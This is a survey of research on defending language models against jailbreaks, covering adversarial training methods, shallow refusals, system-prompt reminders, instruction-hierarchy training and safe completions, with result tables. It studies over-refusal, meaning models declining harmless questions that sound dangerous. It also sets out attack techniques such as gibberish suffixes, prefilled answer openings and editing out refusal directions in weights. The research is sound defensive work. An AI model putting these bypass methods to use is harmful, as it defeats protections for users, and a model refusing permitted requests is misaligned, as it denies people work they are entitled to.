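Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a harmful request, r for a refusal and c for a harmful answer. The model computes activations h(x) from the request, and the attacker adds a change δ to them, chosen from a set of permitted changes T(x), such as all changes below a certain size. P(r | h; θ) and P(c | h; θ) are the probabilities that the model gives the refusal and the harmful answer. The score z is above zero when the refusal is more likely than the harmful answer. E is the average over the training examples.

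The inner part of the formula is the attacker's job: find the change that lowers z the most. The outer part is the developer's: adjust the weights so that z is as high as possible even after that change. Suppose the crossword chatbot normally refuses to print the grid with probability 0.8 and prints it with probability 0.1, so z = log 8, or about 2.1. If the worst change the search can find makes these 0.2 and 0.6, z drops to about −1.1, and that is the number training tries to raise. (Yu and colleagues print z as one logarithm divided by the other, which would fall as refusals became more likely. The difference of the two fits their description of it as a log likelihood ratio.)

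An attacker who works with text can't edit activations directly, so a developer who trains on attack text searches over wordings of the prompt instead. Whether the search is over activations or wordings, the training objective covers only changes inside T(x), and in practice the search only approximates the worst of them. Training may have no effect on kinds of jailbreak that the search never considers.

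The objective also has an easy and useless solution. It contains no harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything would score extremely well.

### Why the harmless examples matter

Gupta and colleagues show how close a model can come to that solution. They trained Llama-3-8B on the half of their jailbreaks that had worked most often. In one version, they alternated the jailbreaks with an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, such as long role-plays that end in an innocent request. As a control, they trained another copy on ordinary harmless prompts alone.

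| Training | Attack success rate | Refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusals of ordinary harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Jailbreaks only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

Training on jailbreaks alone lowered the attack success rate, but the model then refused nearly a third of ordinary harmless prompts. The control shows that further training by itself does not have this effect. If every strange role-play in the training data ends in a refusal, strangeness predicts refusal as well as harm does, so the model may learn to refuse strange prompts even when they are harmless. For example, a newspaper that trained its chatbot only on odd wordings of "print the grid" might find that it also refused oddly worded requests for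 a hint.

Adding the harmless lookalikes undid more than half of the increase in refusals of ordinary prompts, but raised attack success by three percentage points. The model still refused ordinary prompts more than three times as often as the original did. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, showed the same pattern with larger swings. It refused 5.1% of ordinary prompts before this training, 55.1% after training on jailbreaks alone, and 19.0% when the lookalikes were added.

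On WildGuardMix, the second of Gupta and colleagues' three jailbreak tests, the mixed training only cut attack success against the 8B model from 3.2% to 2.9%. When they trained on a random half of the jailbreaks instead of the hardest half, the rate rose to 4.4%. These figures don't quite support their claim that the mixed training kept attack success well below the original level on all three tests. The model trained on the random half did refuse fewer of the lookalikes in the table's test, 30.0% compared with 49.0% for the hardest half. The same three guard models labelled the training data and graded the attacks, so any blind spot they share would make the training look better than it was.

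### What the main variants change

In 2024, researchers proposed several ways to make the cycle of finding jailbreaks and training against them more effective or use less compute. The methods differ mostly in whether they attack the text of the prompt or the activations inside the model during training.

Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) along with HarmBench. R2D2 trains the model on the near-gibberish strings that an automated search adds to harmful requests. Finding one such string took about 20 minutes, far too long to start afresh at every training step, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them as the model changes. At each step it draws eight prompts, uses the search to improve them five times against the current model, and then updates the weights. It restarts a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep the attacks varied.

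R2D2 minimises the sum of three quantities, called losses:

L = −log(1 − P(t | x)) − log P(s | x) + L_SFT

In this formula, x is the attack prompt, t is the harmful opening the search targets, and s is a fixed refusal. The first loss trains the model to make the harmful opening less likely. It is about 2.3 when P(t | x) is 0.9 and about 0.1 when P(t | x) is 0.1. The second loss trains the model to make the refusal more likely. The third, L_SFT, is the usual loss on ordinary instructions and helpful answers, and it keeps the model useful.

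Gibberish attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting 7-billion-parameter model, and over 30% of the time against Llama 2 models of similar and larger size. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike those used in training, such as harmful requests rewritten by another language model. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need to include several kinds of attack. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, the model got 6.0, and a comparable model without R2D2 got 6.5.

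At each step, latent adversarial training looks for a change to the model's activations that would bring out a harmful answer, then trains the model to refuse despite the change. This is much faster than searching for a jailbreak prompt, because activations are numbers that an algorithm can adjust gradually, while words have to be swapped one at a time.

Yu and colleagues found an attack that needs even less computation. Earlier research had suggested that a model's refusals depend heavily on one direction in its activations, the refusal feature. They calculate it by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, using many prompts of each kind. Four kinds of jailbreak all shifted the activations away from this direction. When the researchers restored the feature to its usual value, most of the jailbreaks stopped working, which is better evidence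 than the correlation alone that the shift helps the jailbreaks work.

Their method, refusal-feature adversarial training or ReFAT, removes this feature from harmful prompts during part of the training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. It recalculates the feature every four steps. The model must then learn to recognise harm by other signs. Yu and colleagues trained on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, and added 150 prompts from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous. They compared several methods on Llama-3-8B:

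| Method | Gibberish attacks | Rewriting attacks | XSTest prompts answered | MT-Bench | Forward passes per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.1% | 29.9% | 97.2% | 7.24 | – |
| Refusal training without an attack | 28.3% | 29.1% | 96.4% | 6.85 | 1 |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 90.2% | 6.66 | 2,566 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.1% | 20.7% | 98.0% | 6.54 | 11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 97.6% | 6.98 | 1.5 |

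The last column roughly measures how much computation each method needs, since a forward pass is one run of the model over its input. Refusal training used the same data as ReFAT but did not alter the refusal feature, and it gave no protection against either attack. More examples of refusals were therefore not enough, and the model had to be trained to refuse while under attack.

R2D2 did worse here than its original results might suggest. It lowered the success rate of the gibberish attacks it was designed for by less than five percentage points. On another model, Mistral-7B, it cut the rate from 63.5% to 22.7%, but the model then answered only 80.0% of XSTest prompts, down from 92.4%.

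ReFAT's scores also need some caution. Coalson and Hong left it out of their comparison because it had no official code and they could not reliably reproduce the published results. Yu and colleagues themselves found that in several of the attacks that still succeeded, the model answered in another language or in unfamiliar slang, quite unlike the harmless instructions they had used to calculate the refusal feature.

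Two groups report very different side effects from latent adversarial training. Yu and colleagues found that a Llama-3-8B model trained this way answered 98.0% of XSTest prompts, while Coalson and Hong found that it answered 60.0%. Yu's group used 100 prompts and three judge models, and Coalson and Hong used 50 prompts and searched for refusal phrases. The gap is too wide to be due to chance alone, but the different grading methods may explain it, since phrase searches often misjudge refusals.

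**Redirected representations.** Circuit breakers, another method from 2024, train the model so that when it begins to produce something harmful, its activations turn into what *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) calls meaningless ones, and the answer breaks down. They do not primarily teach the model to refuse. This has the advantage of targeting the harmful content itself, whatever prompt led to it. The developer still needs labelled examples of harmful and harmless text to decide what should trigger the breakdown. Someone whose legitimate request triggers it may get nonsense instead of the polite refusal another model would have given. Yu and colleagues and Coalson and Hong both took their harmful requests from the training prompts collected for circuit breakers.

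**Reasoning over a written policy.** OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It teaches the model the text of the safety rules and trains it to recall the relevant ones and work out how they apply to the request, whereas the other variants teach refusals by example and leave the model to infer the rule. A new disguise changes the wording of a request but not the rule that covers it, so a model that recognizes the disguised request and reasons correctly should reach the same decision.

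### Fail-Closed Alignment

Coalson and Hong argue that current models fail open, meaning that they comply with harmful requests when the refusal mechanism fails. Several features of the activations may contribute to a refusal, but removing one was enough to make four models comply with most harmful requests. Coalson and Hong also found that all six kinds of jailbreak they examined weakened that feature. While ReFAT hardens a model against the loss of one refusal feature, Coalson and Hong set out to give the model several, any of which can trigger a refusal when the others have failed.

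Their method repeats three steps, ten times in all:

1. Find a direction in the activations whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove this direction and every direction found earlier.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests without any of them.

The removal works by projection:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

Here h is the vector of the model's activations at one point in the computation. The columns of the matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the refusal directions found so far. QQᵀh is the part of h that lies along those directions, and h′ is what remains after removing it. Because that part is missing during training, the model can only learn to refuse by building a new mechanism.

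The training loss is L = L_safe + λL_util, where λ sets the weight of the second term. L_safe is low when the model refuses harmful requests after the removal. L_util is low when the model's predictions on harmless prompts stay close to those of the original model with nothing removed. Coalson and Hong used 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones, 200 of them from XSTest. On Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, raising λ from 0 to 2 increased compliance with harmless prompts from 40.8% to 94.5%, while attack success rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. They chose λ = 1.

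The study tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and later added a sixth, Granite-4.1-8B. The six attacks were near-gibberish strings, fluent text evolved by an automated search, rewriting by another language model, templates collected from the internet, persuasion, and scrambled text. The first three were generated afresh against each defended model, a harder test than replaying old prompts. The table shows each figure before and after training. Alpaca is a collection of ordinary instructions, and general ability is the average accuracy on six standard tests of reading and reasoning.

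| Model | Mean attack success | XSTest prompts answered | Alpaca prompts answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 72% → 46% | 99.3% → 97.4% | 58.5% → 57.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 98% → 92% | 98.9% → 98.3% | 61.2% → 61.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 98% → 88% | 97.5% → 97.1% | 61.2% → 60.3% |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 100% → 76% | 97.4% → 96.2% | 67.5% → 67.1% |
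| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | 94% → 96% | 98.7% → 98.4% | 68.4% → 68.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 46.0% → 1.9% | 94% → 100% | 99.5% → 99.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |

Across the first five models, Fail-Closed Alignment brought mean attack success down to 1.6%. The best of the four other defences, latent adversarial training, reached 2.1%, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The other three did significantly worse, at between 3.3% and 11.1%. The case for Fail-Closed Alignment over latent adversarial training therefore depends mainly on its models complying with more harmless prompts, 88.5% on average compared with 77.6%.

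That 88.5% gives equal weight to the ordinary Alpaca prompts, which every version of the method handles well, and the difficult XSTest prompts. On XSTest alone, mean compliance fell from 92.4% to 79.6%, and two of the five models lost more than 20 percentage points. The XSTest figures are rough because each prompt counts for two percentage points and refusals are identified by a phrase search. The training also included other XSTest prompts, so compliance could be lower on other kinds of harmless questions.

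Scrambled text still worked on Gemma2-9B 21.5% of the time, down from 82.0%, a clear weakness that the average attack success rate doesn't show. Latent adversarial training stopped this attack completely on the same model.

To test whether the refusal mechanisms were independent, Coalson and Hong removed the learned directions from Llama3-8B one after another. Even with all ten gone, only 1% of harmful requests succeeded. When they repeated the test on a version of the model trained by removing only the latest direction each time, the rate rose to 97%. However, the last five directions were almost inactive on every kind of prompt, so the model does not seem to have ten working mechanisms. They suspect that the later rounds of training taught the model to refuse in ways that their method of finding directions cannot detect.

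Two further tests went beyond the six attacks. In the first, the attacker could try up to 7,200 random variations of each request. Training cut the attacker's success rate from 98% to 14% on Llama2-7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma2-2B, still far above the 1% averages in the table. In the second, the attacker controlled the opening words of the model's answer, which some developer interfaces allow. This still worked at least 83.5% of the time on Llama3-8B, the model with the best average against the six attacks. Training had taught it to refuse from the beginning of an answer, which evidently did not prepare it to stop partway through a harmful one.

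Coalson and Hong also tested attacks by someone who has the model's weights, which matters for the argument that protection travels with them. Such an attacker can remove the model's refusal features directly. Across four of the models, doing this let through about 75% of harmful requests before the training and 2.5% after it. The attacker can also switch off the individual units that contribute most to refusals. On three of the four original models, this raised attack success to 85% or more with less than an 8% loss of general ability. After the training, attack success exceeded 85% only with a loss of about 19%. Neither test covers further training of the downloaded model, which can also undo refusals.

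All six models are small by the standards of 2026, and none reasons at length before answering. Coalson and Hong caution that reasoning models may refuse by different mechanisms, so their method may not apply directly to them.

### Before and after on production models

Two experiments have measured the effect of further training on models that companies offer to the public, using separate research versions. These had already been through safety training, so the results show what another round can add, but not how much of a released model's resistance comes from counter-training.

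Irpan and colleagues applied their consistency training to Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off, using only about a thousand training examples. Attack success on ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests, fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. The test mixed kinds of jailbreaks the model had trained on with unfamiliar ones, so the figure only partly measures resistance to new attacks.

After this training, the model answered only 75.5% of a set of harmless prompts chosen to look harmful. Because the set had only 191 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66.5% to 83.8%. A gentler version, which trains the model's activations on the disguised prompt to match those on the plain one, left the model answering 88.3% of the harmless prompts. But it also let through 38.1% of jailbreaks, averaged over ClearHarm and a second set, compared with 5.7% for the first method. Irpan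 and colleagues added no harmless examples to the training data so that they could compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding some would solve the problem. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, harmless examples solved only part of it.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to keep to a fixed order of authority, in which the system prompt outranks the user. In a typical task, the system prompt tells GPT-5-Mini to keep a PIN secret, and another language model repeatedly tries to write a message that gets GPT-5-Mini to reveal it. The attacking model sees which attempts worked, so the attacks get harder to resist as GPT-5-Mini improves. A short program checks each answer. The researchers left out requests for dangerous content because a program can't reliably judge the answers to them.

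The training still carried over to such requests. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. In a test with attacks written by people, the share of answers that obeyed the higher-ranking instructions rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Guo and colleagues describe this red-teaming as adaptive, but elsewhere they say their human attacks came from a static collection, so it is unclear whether the attackers could adjust to the trained model.

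To limit false refusals, Guo and colleagues included training tasks that look forbidden but are not. For instance, the system prompt may give a password and state that it isn't confidential, and the model loses the point if it refuses to share it. On new tasks of this type, the model's score rose from 79% to 100%. On a similar test from another source, it slipped from 91% to 90%, so the training did not make the model more cautious in general, but the large gain was limited to tasks like those used in training. Scores in science and mathematics held steady. Ordinary conversation got slightly worse. The model's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66% on questions typical of ChatGPT, and a measure of how well its style suits users fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

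## The case for rewriting how the model refuses

Counter-training adds jailbreaks to a model's training data, often paired with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Advocates of rewriting refusals think the stock sentence is part of the problem, because a model can learn to produce it without learning much about what makes a request harmful. Such a model is easy to jailbreak, because once it gets past its first few words without refusing, it tends to keep answering. It is also prone to refusing harmless questions, because they often contain the same words as harmful ones. If this is right, a better form of refusal could reduce jailbreaks, false refusals or both.

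### Three things called a refusal template

A refusal template can mean safety wording in the system prompt, the form of the refusals in the training examples, or the text a user sees after a refusal. The newspaper with the crossword chatbot could change its system prompt in a few minutes, even if it rents the model from another company. The new wording would help only as far as the model follows it. Changing the training examples means training the model again, which the newspaper can do only if it has the weights or the model's owner offers fine-tuning.

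Rewriting the refusal message is the easiest of the three repairs and has the least effect. It cannot lower the attack success rate, but it can affect whether a user with a legitimate question understands what happened and tries again.

### Safety wording in the system prompt

In the best-known early test, reported in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) placed every user message between two short instructions telling the model to be responsible and not to produce harmful or misleading content. They combined 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website with ten harmful requests to make 580 test messages, and ran the test five times on each of four models.

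| Model | Attack success without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2-13B | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 86.7% | 69.6% |

The 67.2% overstates how well public jailbreaks worked on ChatGPT at the time, because the researchers had kept only prompts that succeeded against it more than 20% of the time. The reminder helped Vicuna least. Vicuna's training had put little emphasis on safety, and Xie and colleagues suggest that a reminder works only if the model has already learned the values it refers to.

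The reminder's wording and position also mattered. Placing instructions both before and after the message worked better than placing them on one side, and a version that praised the model did slightly better than one that warned it. A reminder that GPT-4 had repeatedly revised worked better than the researchers' handwritten one. In a separate test on private email addresses, the reminder cut the success rate of one-step jailbreaks from 62.6% to 21.0% for the more common addresses, but it cut the success rate of multi-step jailbreaks only from 93.2% to 80.0%.

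This study measured jailbreak success and performance on standard language tasks, but not false refusals. Most of the twelve task scores barely changed. The largest drop, from 72.9% to 69.0%, was on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the reminder may have made ChatGPT more likely to choose the neutral answer. None of these tasks includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, the kind a more cautious model would probably refuse.

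All four models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Later work has moved away from handwritten reminders. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses an algorithm to optimise a defensive prefix against attacks, then puts it before the user's message. OpenAI's 2026 experiment with GPT-5-Mini instead trained the model to give the system prompt more weight. After this training, the model behaved unsafely far less often with a safety policy in its system prompt, so the value of safety wording depends heavily on the model.

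### Why the first few words matter so much

The main evidence that refusals are a shallow habit comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave two small safety-trained models 330 harmful requests. Llama 2-7B began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable".

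They then took the base versions of these models, which had not been through safety training, and supplied the first words of a refusal for them to continue. This lowered the share of requests that got a harmful answer from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for the Llama base model, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for the Gemma base model. In ordinary text, "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely precedes a set of instructions, and a model trained on a lot of such text has already learned that pattern. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by changing the first few words of its answers.

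To find out whether training really takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured how much it had changed the models' predictions at each position in a harmful answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Dₖ = Σᵥ P_safe(v | x, h₍<ₖ₎) × log [ P_safe(v | x, h₍<ₖ₎) / P_base(v | x, h₍<ₖ₎) ]

Here x is the request, h₍<ₖ₎ is the harmful answer before position k, and the sum runs over every token v that could come next. Dₖ is zero if the safety-trained model and the base model make the same prediction, and grows as their predictions diverge. Dₖ was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

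The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest, given that token. Suppose the crossword chatbot starts to print the grid with probability 0.001, but finishes it with probability 0.95 once it has started. In ordinary testing, it gives the grid away less than once in a thousand attempts. But a jailbreak that only makes the chatbot start printing the grid will succeed 95% of the time.

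Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example responses don't naturally start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal is rarely penalised for how it would continue after a harmful opening.

When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama model continued it harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time. Developers can also weaken shallow refusals without meaning to. Further training on summaries of everyday dialogue raised the Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. When the researchers repeated that training with a penalty that mostly kept the first five tokens from changing, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly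 as good. This supports their explanation that the model's refusals depend largely on the first few tokens of its answer.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" defends against jailbreaks by training the model on "safety recovery examples", each made up of a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal. The paper uses 256 of these, with harmful beginnings of 0 to 100 tokens. To keep the model useful, it also trains the model to reproduce its original answers to ordinary instructions.

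| Kind of attack on Llama 2-7B | Attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Near-gibberish strings, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Near-gibberish strings, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Unusual sampling settings, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Unusual sampling settings, second set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

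The repair worked very well on attacks that resemble the new training examples, but near-gibberish strings still succeeded almost one time in five. The Llama model lost little general usefulness, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. These tests cover only jailbreaks and ordinary instructions, so they don't show whether the model has started to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

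Later research suggests that refusals need not be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged training method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, averaged over three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations can distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer goes on. The signal is strongest when the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn. So a model's activations may still indicate that its answer is harmful long after the model has stopped being likely to refuse.

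### Refusals that can begin at any point

Decoupled Refusal Training, or DeRTa, goes further than recovery examples in teaching a model to stop partway through an answer. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) first attacked two Llama 3 models 800 times each and counted where refusals began. In the smaller model, 478 refusals began within the first five tokens and two began later. In the larger one, the counts were 441 and two.

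The researchers see two problems with refusing only at the start. The model has to decide from the prompt alone, when a disguised request may become recognisable only as the answer takes shape. And if it decides wrongly, it has never learned to change course. For each harmful request q, DeRTa uses a safe response r and a harmful response h, and minimises the sum of two losses:

L = −log P(r | q, h₍<ₖ₎) − Σₜ log P("sorry" | q, h₍<ₜ₎)

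The first loss trains the model to give the safe response after the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful one, with k chosen at random. This is close to what recovery examples do, with one switch from harmful to safe in each example. The second loss trains the model to output "sorry" at every position in the harmful response. Neither loss rewards the harmful text. If the crossword chatbot had begun to print the grid, the first loss might teach it to stop after the top row, while the second would teach it to stop after every letter.

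Yuan, Jiao and colleagues trained four base models on 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary instructions. They used six kinds of attack and graded the answers by hand, which avoids the errors of phrase searches. On Llama-3-70B, mean attack success was 70.6% after ordinary refusal training and 8.8% after DeRTa. On a Mistral model, it was 77.1% and 12.6%, averaging the figures in the study's results table. (The text gives 79.1% and 8.7%, which don't match the table.)

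By training versions of Llama-3-70B with only one of the losses, they could see how much each contributed:

| Training | Four attacks that need only a prompt | Two attacks that need access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 63.6% | 84.5% |
| Refusals after a harmful beginning | 55.8% | 30.5% |
| "Sorry" at every position | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| Both | 11.8% | 3.0% |

Training on refusals that follow a harmful beginning did little against attacks that need only a prompt, the kind users of a commercial chatbot can try, and most of the gain came from the second loss. This is a reason to be cautious about recovery examples, although the two studies used different models and attacks. The most successful attacks on DeRTa were rewriting the request with another language model, which worked 24.0% of the time, and disguising it as a programming task, which worked 21.5% of the time. The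 programming disguise worked 73.0% of the time against the best competing method.

A refusal is no use if it comes after the dangerous part of an answer. The researchers therefore regraded the answers more strictly, counting any harmful step as a failure, and found that the model almost always refused before giving one.

DeRTa made false refusals much more common. On XSTest, the collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the model refused 64.0% of the time, compared with 18.8% after ordinary refusal training. Training a model to say "sorry" at thousands of different points evidently made its refusals harder to bypass but also easier to trigger. When Yuan, Jiao and colleagues added 200 XSTest examples to the training data, false refusals on the remaining questions fell to 18.0%, while mean attack success rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. This is a good trade if it holds elsewhere, but the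 added examples and the test questions came from the same collection, so the model may refuse more often when a harmless question looks different from those in XSTest.

The researchers also applied DeRTa to the version of Llama-3-70B that Meta had already trained for safety. Mean attack success fell from 34.9% to 2.2%, but the average of three helpfulness scores also fell, from 89.3 to 87.0. DeRTa can therefore make a model more resistant to jailbreaks even after its developer's own safety training.

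### Longer refusals that give reasons

Refusing with a stock sentence might also make it easier for someone with a model's weights to edit out its refusal feature, the direction in the activations that refusals mostly depend on. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that such edits work because refusals are so short and alike that the model represents them in one place.

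The researchers had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal starts with a neutral overview of the topic, then declines the request and gives an ethical reason. The crossword chatbot, for example, might explain how the newspaper publishes its solutions, decline to reveal tomorrow's, and add that revealing them would spoil the puzzle for other readers. They trained three small models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions, then removed the main refusal direction from each model.

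| Model | Original: refusals before and after the edit | With longer refusals: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 100.0% → 20.7% | 100.0% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100.0% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100.0% → 96.7% |

The training lowered scores on a broad knowledge test by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. The edit then damaged the retrained models more than the originals. The retrained Llama 2's score, for instance, dropped to 41.8% after the edit, compared with 46.8% for the edited original, and about one in ten of its responses became incoherent. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusing had become harder to separate from the model's other abilities.

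The longer wording may not account for all of the protection, because the retrained models had also seen thousands more refusals than the originals. Training a third group on short refusals to the same prompts would show how much the longer wording contributes. The edit also removed only one direction, and an attacker with the weights could look for others.

These results measure refusals of plainly worded harmful questions after edits to the model's weights. They don't cover jailbreak prompts or false refusals, so a company that keeps its weights private can't use them to predict how longer refusals would affect its users or attackers.

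### Training on the reasons alone

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tried to reduce false refusals by finding which part of a training refusal causes them. They split each refusal into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reasons that follow it. They then wrote several versions of the same 256 refusals, mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary instructions, and trained separate copies of four base models on these mixtures. The requests stayed the same and the reasons changed as little as possible, so differences between copies of the same model should mostly come from the form of the refusal.

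The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The harmful requests are from MaliciousInstruct, a set of plainly worded ones.

| Refusals in the training data | XSTest questions answered (Llama, Mistral) | Harmful requests answered (Llama, Mistral) |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reasons | 39%, 49% | 2%, 0% |
| Reasons, then statement | 60%, 60% | 4%, 2% |
| Statement only | 48%, 56% | 2%, 1% |
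| Reasons only | 71%, 75% | 6%, 6% |
| Reasons only, naming the request | 80%, 83% | 5%, 8% |

Llama answered about twice as many of the harmless questions when its training examples contained only reasons that named the request. For instance, "counterfeiting money is illegal" worked better than "this kind of behavior is illegal". Moving the stock statement to the end also helped a good deal. But the models trained on reasons alone answered a few more of the plainly harmful requests.

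Kim and Kim also measured jailbreak success on four public benchmarks. Compared with the usual form of refusal, training on reasons alone barely changed the average success rate, which went from 21% to 20% for Llama and from 16% to 15% for Mistral. Training on the stock statement alone gave the highest averages, 25% for Llama and 27% for Mistral, which suggests that the reasons teach the model something useful about harm.

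Further experiments looked at why the stock statement does damage. In one, the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every set of reasons. The phrase has nothing to do with refusing, yet the share of XSTest questions that Llama answered fell from 71% to 44%. In another, they used 15 differently worded refusal statements instead of one, and Llama answered 55% of the questions, up from 39%, though removing the statement altogether helped more. A fixed opening seems to do harm mainly because it never varies, so the model can learn to produce it whenever a suspicious word appears.

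The third experiment tied the stock statement to a single word. In one version of the training data, only refusals of requests containing "shoot" began with the statement. Llama then answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, such as those about photography, compared with 88% when no refusal had a statement. The effect was similar for "drug" and "steal", and smaller for "kill". The result for "money" is less clear, because compliance fell from 60% to 36% when the statement was tied to that word, but also fell to 42% when it was tied to any of the other four.

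Rewriting refusals can work without any training. Kim and Kim put example refusals into the prompt of the Llama base model. It answered 52% of XSTest questions when the examples included both a refusal statement and reasons, and 81% when they included only reasons. A business that rents a model could try something similar in its system prompt, although a commercial model that has already learned stock refusals may respond less to the examples than a base model does.

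A refusal that only gives reasons may also leave the user unsure whether the system has refused. If the crossword chatbot replies that early solutions would spoil the puzzle, the user might think a politer request would work. *ALTSTEER* (2026) tries to address this problem by adjusting the model's activations while it answers, to keep the refusal clear and add an explanation and constructive alternatives.

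### Safe completions

OpenAI's safe-completion method changes what the model is rewarded for during training. In refusal training, the model decides whether a request is acceptable and then either answers or declines. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that this makes the response depend too much on the user's wording. They asked o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, the same technical question about fireworks in neutral wording and in slightly more suspicious wording. The model answered the neutral version in full and refused the other outright.

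Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. It builds on deliberative alignment, in which the model learns to reason about written safety rules. In the first stage, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, two graders score each answer from zero to one, and the reward is their product:

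r = h × s

Here s is how well the answer keeps to the safety rules and h is how helpful it is. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and suggesting something else. The crossword chatbot might get these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Reply | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole grid | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| "Sorry, no help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
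| The publication time and a hint for 14 across | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The full answer to 14 across | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

A severe violation earns nothing, however helpful it is, and a flat refusal earns very little. The last row shows a weakness of multiplying the scores. A minor violation can earn more than a completely safe answer if it is helpful enough, so the result depends on how strictly the safety grader marks borderline cases.

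OpenAI also changed its rules on illicit behaviour to fit the new training. The model now considers whether its answer would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the request resembles one for criminal advice. For example, it can describe common methods of car theft in general terms. It should still refuse to give otherwise permitted information to a user who states an intention to cause harm.

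Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT to compare two research models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which uses safe completions but is also newer and more capable, on the same prompts. A reasoning model graded four answers to each prompt and sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use, meaning that the user's purpose was unclear.

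In the controlled comparison, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and made little difference on other prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones, but some of that gap may be due to other differences between the models. The controlled comparison is better evidence for the method, and it shows a smaller benefit.

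Helpfulness rose in both comparisons. In the controlled one, it rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point, on a scale from 1 to 4, on malicious prompts. Part of that gain on malicious prompts comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal a 1 and a refusal with useful alternatives a 3. The average also leaves out unsafe answers.

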